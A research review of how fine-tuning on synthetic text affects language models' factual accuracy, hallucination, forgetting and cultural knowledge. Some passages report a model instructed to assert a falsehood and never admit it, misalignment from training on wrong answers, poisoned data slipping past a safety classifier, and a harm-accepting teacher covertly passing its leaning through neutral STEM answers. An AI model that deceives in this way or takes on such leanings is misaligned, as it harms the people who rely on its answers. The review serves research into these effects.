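*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's output back to its training data, includes an experiment in which models were fine-tuned on a mixture of true facts and deliberately corrupted ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably learned many of the facts in pre-training, became no better at stating the true ones but gave the corrupted answers far more often. Models with one billion parameters learned both the true and the corrupted facts.

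How firmly a student model learns an error seems to depend on how consistently the training data repeat it. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a "delusion" as a wrong answer that a model gives with more confidence than its average for correct answers. They fine-tuned a model on questions about fictional entities, so that earlier knowledge could not interfere, and mixed in wrong answers made by adding, deleting or changing characters. The wrong answers to a question were all identical in some of the data, while in the rest only a quarter to three-quarters of them were.

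As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell and delusions became more common. Both changes were faster when the wrong answers were identical. When the wrong answers varied, the model still made errors but was less confident in them.

This suggests that grounding should produce fewer false statements but may leave the student more confident in the ones that remain. A teacher model that guesses a date may give a different one each time, while a grounded one repeats its source's mistake. This conclusion is an inference, because Xu and colleagues used random alterations instead of a teacher's plausible mistakes.

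Confident errors are also harder to train away. In a separate test on ordinary trivia, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. When half the training answers were refusals, the model declined to answer 73% of the test questions it had previously got wrong with high confidence, compared with 91% of those it had got wrong with lower confidence.

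Training a student model on wrong answers may not erase the right ones it has already learned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, in five grades from slightly wrong to absurd. The model then wrote answers about as wrong as those it had trained on. But when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the true answer a higher probability.

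These models also behaved worse on unrelated questions designed to bring out harmful or deceptive answers. The share of misaligned answers, roughly those that were harmful or deceptive, was 4% after training on mildly wrong arithmetic and over 60% after training on the most absurd arithmetic.

The same pattern appeared when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models a single false version of a recent event. For each of 12 events, they generated one set of training data with a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and another with a model given a coherent account of a world in which it was true. The data from the second model caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the fine-tuned model's internal activations came to represent the falsehood as true. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of data.

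Most hallucinations in synthetic text are plausible statements about obscure subjects, so they seldom contradict what the student has learned well. By this account, they should have little effect on its general behaviour, though they may teach it falsehoods all the more effectively. However, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave significantly more dangerous answers when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. When most of the data was incorrect, subtle errors tended to do more harm than obvious ones, the opposite of what Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found. The effect of subtle errors also faded faster as the share of correct data grew.

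### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Researchers had long suspected that training a model on unfamiliar facts could encourage hallucination even when the facts are true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and all the training answers were correct.

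To find out which facts the model already had, they put each question to it ten times, each time after a different set of four example questions. Each time they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn at random from its probabilities. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

| Category | Before fine-tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
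| Maybe known | The most probable answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only randomly drawn answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on facts that were in none of them. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest. A simple equation fitted the results well:

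accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / |D|) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / |D|)

Accuracy is a percentage and |D| is the number of training examples. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

The damage was much greater when the model trained only on unknown facts. When training stopped early, it still answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly. After 50 passes through the data, it answered only 55.8% correctly, although nothing in the data had contradicted those answers. A model that trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%.

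Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and removing the unknown facts then made almost no difference. A model trained on maybe-known facts scored 43.6% overall, compared with 40.5% for one trained on highly known facts, because it got better at questions it had previously answered inconsistently.

The model also got worse, though by less, at answering types of questions that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to give answers that its existing knowledge did not support.

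### Learning to answer regardless

Their next experiment supports that suggestion. They took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers about those facts with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model trained on the original dataset answered everything and got 43.0% right. The replacement reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36% of all questions, but it also reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. With further training, the new model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, while the other model's fell to 38.8%.

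Text from a large teacher model often includes facts that a small student model lacks. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether this makes small models hallucinate more. They asked two early Meta models, LLaMA 7B and the larger LLaMA 13B, trivia questions and built a training set from each model's answers, keeping the correct ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA 7B on each set and tested them on about 17,500 new questions.

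Training on the larger model's answers increased wrong answers by an average of 125% across the five checkpoints tested. It also increased correct answers by 11% and reduced "I don't know" responses by 16%. The student gave about 1,575 more answers on average, half of them right and half wrong.

False training answers are an unlikely cause, because Wee and Baghdadi checked the training answers against the reference answers. But the larger model's dataset also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", which Wee and Baghdadi acknowledge probably explains why the student declined less often. The experiment therefore cannot show whether unfamiliar facts or fewer refusals in the training data made the student guess more.

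Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, avoided this problem by keeping the number of refusals fixed. They started from a crowd-sourced set of prompts and answers and split each answer into atomic claims. For every factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the student, Qwen 3 4B, answered each twice before fine-tuning. They counted a claim as known if the student recalled it fairly consistently. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test, even though people had written the answers for general use.

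They then made three versions of the data that differed in the share of known claims. Each version had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The table shows what the three students did when asked for biographies of 500 people:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
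| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The first student refused far more often than the others, although its training data contained no more refusals than theirs. A plausible explanation is that its data consistently paired familiar facts with answers and unfamiliar facts with refusals. Mixing in unfamiliar claims makes that pattern less consistent, which would explain why the 50% version did almost as much harm as the 0% version.

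Refusing has a drawback, since the first student also stated the fewest true claims. The three versions also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims per training answer in the first and 12.6 in the last. The experiment used a single small model, but it is the clearest evidence here that unfamiliar content can itself cause a model to answer beyond its knowledge.

### Damage to facts the model already had

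In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied why a model would forget answers it used to give correctly, which a habit of guessing does not readily explain. They trained models on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, drawn from the same kind of Wikidata questions. They then tested the models on other highly known facts, so a wrong answer meant that a model had lost something it could do before. Most of the results come from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, but Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trends.

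In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As the model learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the unknown facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

They then tried updating only part of the model. Attention layers combine information from different words in a text, while feed-forward layers process each word's representation separately and are thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge.

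| Layers updated | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the format and preserved old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. This is useful for a developer who wants a student model to adopt a style of answering, and it would also limit how many of the teacher's false statements the student learns. It doesn't help if the dataset is meant to add knowledge.

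For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a frozen copy, and then continued training on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. They call the copy a teacher, but it writes no training text. The loss to minimise is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_distill(θ; θ₁)

L_distill(θ; θ₁) = average of τ² × KL( softmax(z₁/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ) )

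The current model's parameters are θ, and the frozen copy's are θ₁. L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The copy and the current model give each possible next token scores z₁ and z, which softmax turns into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities are from the copy's, and is zero when they match. The average covers every token position in the training examples. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest scores, and λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty.

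With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts, with a gap of less than 1.5 points. Held-out accuracy was 91% with self-distillation and between 78% and 84% with methods that limited changes in the model's parameters instead of its predictions.

Lists of isolated facts are an unusual training set, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Another language model wrote Alpaca, which makes it a test on real synthetic text. They measured accuracy on held-out facts and how often an LLM judge preferred the model's answers:

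| Method | Answers preferred | Held-out facts at the end | Fall from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

Overall, the model lost only about 2.6 points of accuracy compared with its starting point. The 7.4-point fall is larger because it is measured from the higher accuracy the model reached early in training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset like Alpaca therefore seems to do mild damage, which self-distillation avoids without lowering the quality of the answers.

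### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might be learning to answer regardless of which facts it has stored, it might be running out of capacity for facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

To compare these explanations, they taught the model invented locations, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena (Bergamo and Pasadena). Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the name-like locations reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points. Random identifiers reduced it by at most 4 points at any scale, so limited capacity cannot be the main problem.

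They also tested intermediate cases by replacing one or two pieces of each name with random characters. With 10,000 facts, forgetting rose from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 points for the intermediate cases and 10.3 points for full names. Forgetting was greater when the model's representations of the invented places more closely resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning.

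A simplified model of memory explains why similarity would matter. Suppose that the network stores each fact by linking a vector k for the subject to a vector for the answer. Learning a new fact then changes the scores of possible answers for an old subject in proportion to ⟨k_new, k_old⟩, the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier has little overlap with Milan, so it has little effect. Over many new facts, the chance of forgetting an old one is roughly

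P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function and m is the margin by which the correct answer originally beat its closest rival. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in the vectors. Kaplan and colleagues offer this as a guide to which facts are more at risk, not as a way to calculate exact rates.

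Synthetic text could cause the same interference, although this is an inference that the experiment did not test. Teacher models invent plausible names, such as the Guntur Uppala Kambam market in the TALES stories, and the student model probably represents such names similarly to those of real markets. The student would most easily lose facts it holds with a small margin, which likely include many facts about places with little digital text. However, the models in the experiment were trained until they had learned every invented fact, whereas a made-up market may appear only once in a synthetic dataset.

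The experiment does not entirely rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues assume that the habit would spread whatever the new names look like, but a model could learn to guess about names that resemble cities and not about those that resemble serial numbers. That would also fit the results for the intermediate names. Interference is the better explanation for lost facts, partly because the internal representations of held-out places shifted about twice as much after training on name-like locations as on random identifiers. Interference does not explain the extra refusals that Becker and colleagues observed, so both effects are probably real.

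In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a small model the facts for 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people. When every fine-tuning question about one attribute, such as university, concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it did know. Including some known people in the questions about that attribute made the drop considerably smaller.

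As accuracy fell, the model also gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. This would explain why the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Synthetic data often follow a template, so this kind of spread could be common.

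The evidence that this shift in attention causes the errors is mixed. When Dang and colleagues restricted changes to the attention layers' output, accuracy improved, but on some tests the weight on names fell even further. For datasets with many unfamiliar facts, they suggest putting some familiar ones at the end of training, which works better than mixing the same examples throughout. With familiar facts as 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on familiar facts.

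### Training a model on its own text

If unfamiliar facts do so much harm, a model might learn more from its own writing than from a more accurate source. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with three models of about seven billion parameters. For the biographies, one set of training texts came from the openings of Wikipedia articles (the "gold" documents), and the other came from the models, each of which wrote ten biographies of every person.

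The researchers split the texts into atomic claims and filtered them in two ways. The document filter kept claims that the person's Wikipedia article supported. The other filter was a probe, a small classifier that used a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim was true. Another model joined the remaining claims into a new text, or wrote a refusal if none were left. Because shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors, the researchers kept the same number of claims per text in every version.

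For Mistral 7B, the results on biographies of new people were:

| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Gold documents | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Gold documents, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, filtered by documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
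| Own text, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Text filtered by the probe was less accurate than text filtered by documents, but student models trained on it were more accurate. It gave the best result for all three models and all three subjects tested (biographies, plots and medical terms), although in one case it beat the document filter by only 0.1 points.

Much of the rise from 29.6% to 76.6% comes from the model making fewer claims. Before training, a typical answer contained roughly 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones. Afterwards it contained about 8 supported claims and between two and three unsupported ones, and the model declined to write 29% of the biographies. A reader might prefer the shorter answer, but would get less than half as much correct information from it.

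Training on a random selection of claims from Mistral's own text raised the supported share to 53.4%, almost as much as training on Wikipedia did, and that part of the gain has nothing to do with truth. The difference between 53.4% and 76.6% is better evidence for the probe, because the two students wrote answers of similar length and abstained about equally often.

Vagueness may still explain part of that gap. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed than claims that only the document filter accepted. A claim like "She was a scientist" is easier to support than one that names her laboratory, so a student model trained on many vague claims could score well while providing little information.

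The comparison with gold documents also has a weakness. Each person had only one gold document but ten generated ones, so the researchers trained on the gold documents for ten times as many steps. Gekhman and colleagues found that unfamiliar facts do more harm the longer a model trains on them, so the longer training may have put the gold documents at a disadvantage.

Becker and colleagues found no benefit from training a model on its own unfiltered text. When a model was trained on its own answers to factual questions, 34.0% of its biographical claims were supported, compared with 36.0% for one trained on the original human answers. The figure rose to 42.3% when they removed self-written claims that Wikipedia did not support. The highest figure, 56.2%, came from training on the human answers without the claims that the model could not recall, but that model refused 252 of the 500 requests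 and produced about half as many supported claims as one trained on the unedited answers.

Selecting claims that match what the model has learned seems to help whether a person or the model wrote them. Mistral's results support this, since applying the probe to the Wikipedia text also raised the supported share, from 54.9% to 66.9%. Having the model write the text does not in itself help, because its text can include guesses.

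### Familiar facts and true facts

These findings are consistent with each other if a claim's truth and its familiarity to the student are separate properties. A correct birth date copied from Wikipedia may be unfamiliar to the student, and training on it can encourage guessing and disturb what the student knows about similar people. A filter based on what the student can recall would let through false claims that are familiar, such as common misconceptions. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports better results from less accurate text, apparently because unfamiliar true claims did more harm in its experiments than the false claims that remained.

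Truth and familiarity also need different checks. A developer can check whether a fact is true once, but has to test whether it is familiar separately for each model being trained. A dataset that a large model already knows almost completely could be full of unfamiliar facts for a small one. Small models often train on text generated by large ones, so checking that text only for truth would miss this problem.

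A familiarity filter also defeats the purpose of some datasets. If a developer generates text about Kerala because the student knows too little about it, the filter will remove much of what the student most needs to learn. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that a model that trains on its own filtered text may learn to abstain most often about the groups of people it knows least about. In such cases, it is better to keep the unfamiliar facts, check them carefully against a source, and use a method such as self-distillation to protect what the student already knows.

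## How cultural errors pass from teacher to student

A student model learns the settings, details and phrases that recur in its teacher's text, as well as the facts. It can therefore still learn a distorted picture of Kerala even if every fact in the dataset has been checked.

### What a student can pick up

The simplest cultural error for a student model to learn is a wrong fact. For example, a student trained on the invented reply about Onam may learn that families float a brass key down the river.

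A student can also learn from its teacher which country to assume by default. Suppose the Malayalam prompts in a dataset ask about weddings, school or money without naming a place, and the teacher answers as if the reader lived in the United States. Every answer may be true of the United States, but the student learns to give American answers to questions in Malayalam.

A narrow range of examples misleads a student even when each example is accurate. If a teacher writes 10,000 stories set in Kerala and 8,000 of them feature the backwaters, a student that matches its training data closely will put backwaters in about 80% of its own Kerala stories and the Kochi metro in hardly any.

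Unnatural language spreads the same way. If the training responses contain English idioms translated word for word, or Indonesian words in Sundanese sentences, the student learns to write like that.

A multiple-choice question can show whether a student has learned the false custom about the brass key, but not which details the student would choose for a story or how the student's prose would sound to a native speaker. It can show a default setting only if it leaves the country open. Researchers rely heavily on multiple choice to judge students, so the evidence is much better for facts than for the other problems.

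### Ten teachers compared

For *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda and colleagues had ten models write training data in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese, using the Generate, Translate and Respond methods in equal parts. Each dataset had 10,500 prompt-response pairs, and they repeated the process three times. Across these and follow-up experiments, they generated over 1.4 million examples and trained 240 student models.

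They ranked the teachers by a score with two halves. One half describes the data:

Data quality = average of z(d_x), z(d_y), z(−log(1 + PPL)) and z(R)

The diversity measures d_x and d_y are the average distances between prompts and between responses, after another model converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning. PPL is perplexity, which is low when the student's base model predicts a response well. R is an LLM judge's rating from 1 to 5. The function z puts the measures on a common scale by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its mean.

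The other half describes the student. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers calculated the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − base model's score) / (reference model's score − base model's score)

The reference is the same base model fine-tuned by its own developers. A PGR of 1 therefore means the synthetic data worked as well as the developers' data. The final score is z(data quality + average PGR). The last two columns of the table show the published results averaged over the six languages.

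| Teacher | Final score | Judge's rating | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.726 | 4.1 | 0.95 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.706 | 4.0 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.595 | 4.1 | 0.72 |
| Command A | 0.546 | 4.1 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.469 | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.461 | 3.7 | 0.84 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 | 0.312 | 2.9 | 1.14 |
| IBM Granite Micro | 0.304 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.140 | 3.1 | 0.45 |
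| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.356 | 2.2 | 0.76 |

Llama 3.1 70B ranked ninth, behind a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters. The base model predicted Llama's text more easily than text from Gemma 3 27B, the top-ranked teacher, in five of the six languages. Llama still ranked lower because the judge rated its responses poorly, especially in Japanese (2.5, against 4.0 for Gemma) and Arabic (2.7 against 3.9), and because its students improved so little. Language coverage may be part of the reason, since Llama 3.1 covers eight languages and Gemma 3 covers more than 100. But the Granite models cover 116 and ranked just above Llama.

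Neither a teacher's size nor its own benchmark results significantly predicted its final score. Only nine models had a known size, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, a developer can't assume the largest available model will make the best teacher.

The ranking also depends on combining PGR with the judge's ratings. Granite 4.0, with 3 billion parameters, had the highest average PGR even though the judge gave its text the second-lowest rating. Its lead comes from one unusual result in Arabic, where only its students had a positive PGR. In Czech, the students of seven teachers had the same average PGR, so those teachers' scores differed only because of the ratings of their data.

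### How much of the score concerns culture

Of the three benchmarks, only Global-MMLU Lite concerns culture. It consists of multiple-choice questions that native speakers adapted from an English test. The others cover mathematics and general chat. Global-MMLU Lite makes up a sixth of the score, and Miranda and colleagues report only the average of the three benchmarks, so their results don't show which teacher's students did best on it. The judge's instructions mention cultural nuance, but its single rating also covers grammar, helpfulness and harmlessness.

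A follow-up in Tagalog measured culture more directly. A native speaker, who was one of the researchers, rated 50 examples from each of three teachers without knowing which teacher had written them:

| Teacher | Fluency, out of 5 | Cultural accuracy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2.48 | 3.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.10 | 4.22 |

Aya's text was less fluent than GPT-4o mini's but more accurate about the Philippines, so a pipeline that selected for fluency would have chosen the less accurate text.

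The difference was much smaller in the students. On FilBench, a set of tests about Filipino language and culture, Gemma's student scored 49.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o mini's scored 47.7. FilBench also covers reading comprehension and standard language-processing tasks, which could hide a larger difference in cultural knowledge. The native speaker rated only the teachers' text, so it is unknown whether the students reproduced its faults.

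Teachers also tended to score higher in languages that make up a larger share of Common Crawl. The rank correlation was 0.886, though across only six languages. None of the six is truly low-resource, and Miranda and colleagues recommend that developers working in low-resource languages collect some real data as well.

### Translated and grounded text in UPDESH

The source of cultural content is easier to examine in UPDESH because Chitale and colleagues translated one part of the dataset from English and generated the other from Wikipedia. The translated part, which covers reasoning, has 7.3 million of the 9.5 million records. Questions based on festivals, food and other cultural topics make up about 374,000, or 4% of the total.

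The researchers compared students trained on UPDESH with students trained on three earlier datasets. Bactrian-X pairs translated English instructions with generated answers. The Aya Collection combines translations with templates and material from volunteers. IndicAlign is also mostly translated, but includes generated conversations based on Wikipedia pages about India. The UPDESH students came first on 7 of 12 tests when the base model was Llama 3.1 8B, and on 8 when it was Phi-4. They also had the highest average scores for translation involving 16 languages missing from the training data, such as Bhojpuri and Maithili.

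These results provide little evidence about culture. Most of the tests of understanding are multiple choice, and four of the five tests of generation are translation exercises. UPDESH contains about 418,000 translation examples, so its students were trained on much of what the generation tests measure.

To find out what each half of the dataset contributed, the researchers trained students on one half at a time. The scores are averages out of 100:

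| Training data | Llama, understanding | Llama, generation | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 |
| Translated reasoning | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| Wikipedia-based | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 |

Chitale and colleagues conclude that their grounded method is better than plain translation. The Wikipedia-based half did better on every measure, but the two halves contain different tasks. For example, all the translation practice is in the Wikipedia-based half. A Phi-4 student whose score fell from 28.6 to 1.8 after training may have been writing out chains of reasoning when the test asked for a translation. A fairer comparison would use the same tasks in both halves and change only the source of the content.

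### A contest on everyday questions

The later part of the UPDESH evaluation addresses culture more directly. The researchers collected everyday questions from Indian communities and had seven Phi-4 students answer them. GPT-4o picked the better answer in 91,982 head-to-head comparisons. A student's Elo rating rises when it wins, and rises more when it beats a highly rated opponent. A student with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

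| Training data | Elo rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| UPDESH, with shorter training sequences | 1696 | 71.1% |
| IndicAlign | 1659 | 66.9% |
| UPDESH | 1607 | 61.8% |
| UPDESH, translated half | 1537 | 46.4% |
| UPDESH, Wikipedia-based half | 1483 | 52.1% |
| Bactrian-X | 1311 | 26.2% |
| Aya Collection | 1208 | 8.8% |

Standard UPDESH scored 52 points below IndicAlign. It ranked first only when the researchers halved the maximum length of the training sequences, which added 89 points without changing the data. Training settings can therefore matter at least as much as the choice between two datasets.

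The student trained on the Wikipedia-based half won more of its comparisons than the student trained on the translated half, but had a lower Elo rating. The Elo result seems to count against the claim that grounding is what teaches culture. Win rate is probably the better guide, though, because Elo ratings depend on the order of the contests and every student took part in about 26,000 comparisons against the same field. By win rate, grounding helps a little, and combining the two halves helps more.

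GPT-4o made all these judgements, and it had agreed less closely with native speakers on cultural nuance than on toxicity. Chitale and colleagues also warn that Wikipedia may favour well-documented urban customs over the customs of rural areas and minorities. A student model could then answer a question about a festival correctly but describe only the best-known version of it.

### Simulated conversations

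Some researchers generate text specifically to change a model's cultural behaviour. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B play both sides of everyday conversations set in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom. The prompts described each culture with labels from cross-cultural psychology, such as "highly hierarchical" for China. GPT-4 filtered the results, leaving 509 conversations. A model then labelled each turn with the speaker's intent and, where it seemed relevant, the cultural expectation behind it.

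The students trained on both the conversations and the intents. The researchers tested them with 44 questions on social values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Each student answered as 1,000 survey respondents from each country, given details such as age, occupation and region.

Llama 3.1 8B improved the most. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers and the real ones fell from 0.601 to 0.511, where zero is a perfect match, and its accuracy on individual answers rose from 31.6% to 39.7%. Mistral 7B barely changed. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, but its initial answers were already closer to the survey than Llama's final ones.

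Training the same Llama model on other material had much less effect. Two sets of mathematics problems reduced the divergence only to 0.590 and 0.582. Conversations about facts from Wikipedia pages on each culture left it at 0.601, and role-played conversations about foods, holidays and music raised it to 0.613. Training a model on a country's facts and customs evidently doesn't make it answer more like people from that country, at least when the training set is this small.

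Liu and colleagues also asked two annotators from each country to judge the intents in five conversations. The annotators accepted 61% of the cultural intents for Germany, 71% for Mexico, 75% for China, 89% for the United Kingdom and 92% for Japan. In one published example, a Chinese security guard offers to escort a tourist to the toilet, and the offer is labelled as showing the respect that Chinese culture expects towards an older person. The guard might just be helpful. A student trained on many such labels could learn to attribute ordinary politeness to nationality.

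Llama 3.1 8B's match with the survey improved most for Germany, where annotators rejected the largest share of cultural intents. Five conversations per country are too few to establish a pattern, and annotators sometimes gave the same text opposite labels. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a better survey score as evidence that the training text portrayed people well. The survey measures values, and a model can reproduce German opinions on average while writing about Germans in ways they find implausible.

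The choice of teacher also mattered. When Qwen2.5 32B wrote the conversations, the student's divergence fell only to 0.562. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to having fewer usable conversations and partly to faults such as mixing languages within a conversation.

### Hundreds of thousands of cultural instructions

Pham, Li and colleagues (*CULTUREINSTRUCT*, 2025) worked on a far larger scale and focused on knowledge. They searched about 2.5 billion documents for cultural content, kept 214,000, and used a specialised model to turn these into questions and answers. They then removed near-duplicates, which left about 430,000 examples in English, and added several existing datasets about culture.

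The students improved considerably on CulturalBench, a difficult multiple-choice test. Qwen2 7B rose from 47.6% to 67.5%, and Qwen2 72B from 65.1% to 74.0%. The gains on another test, CANDLE, are weaker evidence because the added data included CANDLE's training set. On an etiquette test, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 13 points for the Middle East and Africa but lost 2 points for North America and Europe.

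CAMeL, one of the tests, measures how strongly a model favors Western names, foods and places over Arab ones when it fills gaps in Arabic sentences. After training on English text, Qwen2 7B's bias score fell from 47.5 to 41.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 51.4 to 49.2, so cultural knowledge can carry over into another language to some extent. But a student model may score much better on cultural knowledge and still keep most of its Western bias.

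Pham and colleagues also found that their students matched opinion surveys more closely, which seems to conflict with the finding that cultural facts leave values unchanged. The difference in scale or the added datasets, some of which describe social norms, could explain this. The students may also have become less extreme in their answers, since Llama 3.1 8B moved closer to respondents in the United States, Japan, Germany and China all at once, by between 6 and 10 points on a 100-point scale.

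These gains came with lower scores on other tests. Qwen2 7B fell from 80.0% to 73.6% on a test of everyday common sense, and all four models tested did worse on difficult science questions. Mixing in general-purpose training data restored most of Qwen's lost common-sense score but reduced its CulturalBench score from 67.5% to 62.1%.

The quality of the data is uncertain. An LLM judge rated 87% of the generated examples as excellent, but it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on only 71% of a sample of 234. It sometimes missed invented content, such as a summary that listed sections on history and culture that the source document did not contain. Pham and colleagues found no change on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and conclude that the training does not make models less factual. But a student could learn many false details about Vietnamese cooking without its TruthfulQA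 score changing.

### Leanings in text with no cultural content

The cultural material in all these datasets is visible, so a reader could in principle inspect it. Mathematics and science answers seem safer, so Chitale and colleagues were willing to translate their reasoning tasks. A word problem about dollars and baseball would still have an American setting, but a developer could find and change it.

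A leaning would be harder to deal with if it passed to the student through text with no visible trace of it. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) showed that this can happen with attitudes to safety. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when this helped it reach a goal, and another copy to avoid such risks. Both copies then answered questions in science, mathematics and engineering. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained students on the correct answers.

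The students were tested on business scenarios in which the more effective option might hurt someone. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other one. For Granite 4.1 8B, a model from a different company, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and Granite showed hardly any difference.

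Part of the signal lies in small choices of wording. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two Qwen teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the difference between the two students shrank from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions did not have this effect. Paraphrasing the answers with another model changed the size of the difference but never removed it. Later supervised fine-tuning on safety data made the students much less cautious, while safety training on preferences between answers made them more cautious. Even after the preference training, students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of an unmodified one.

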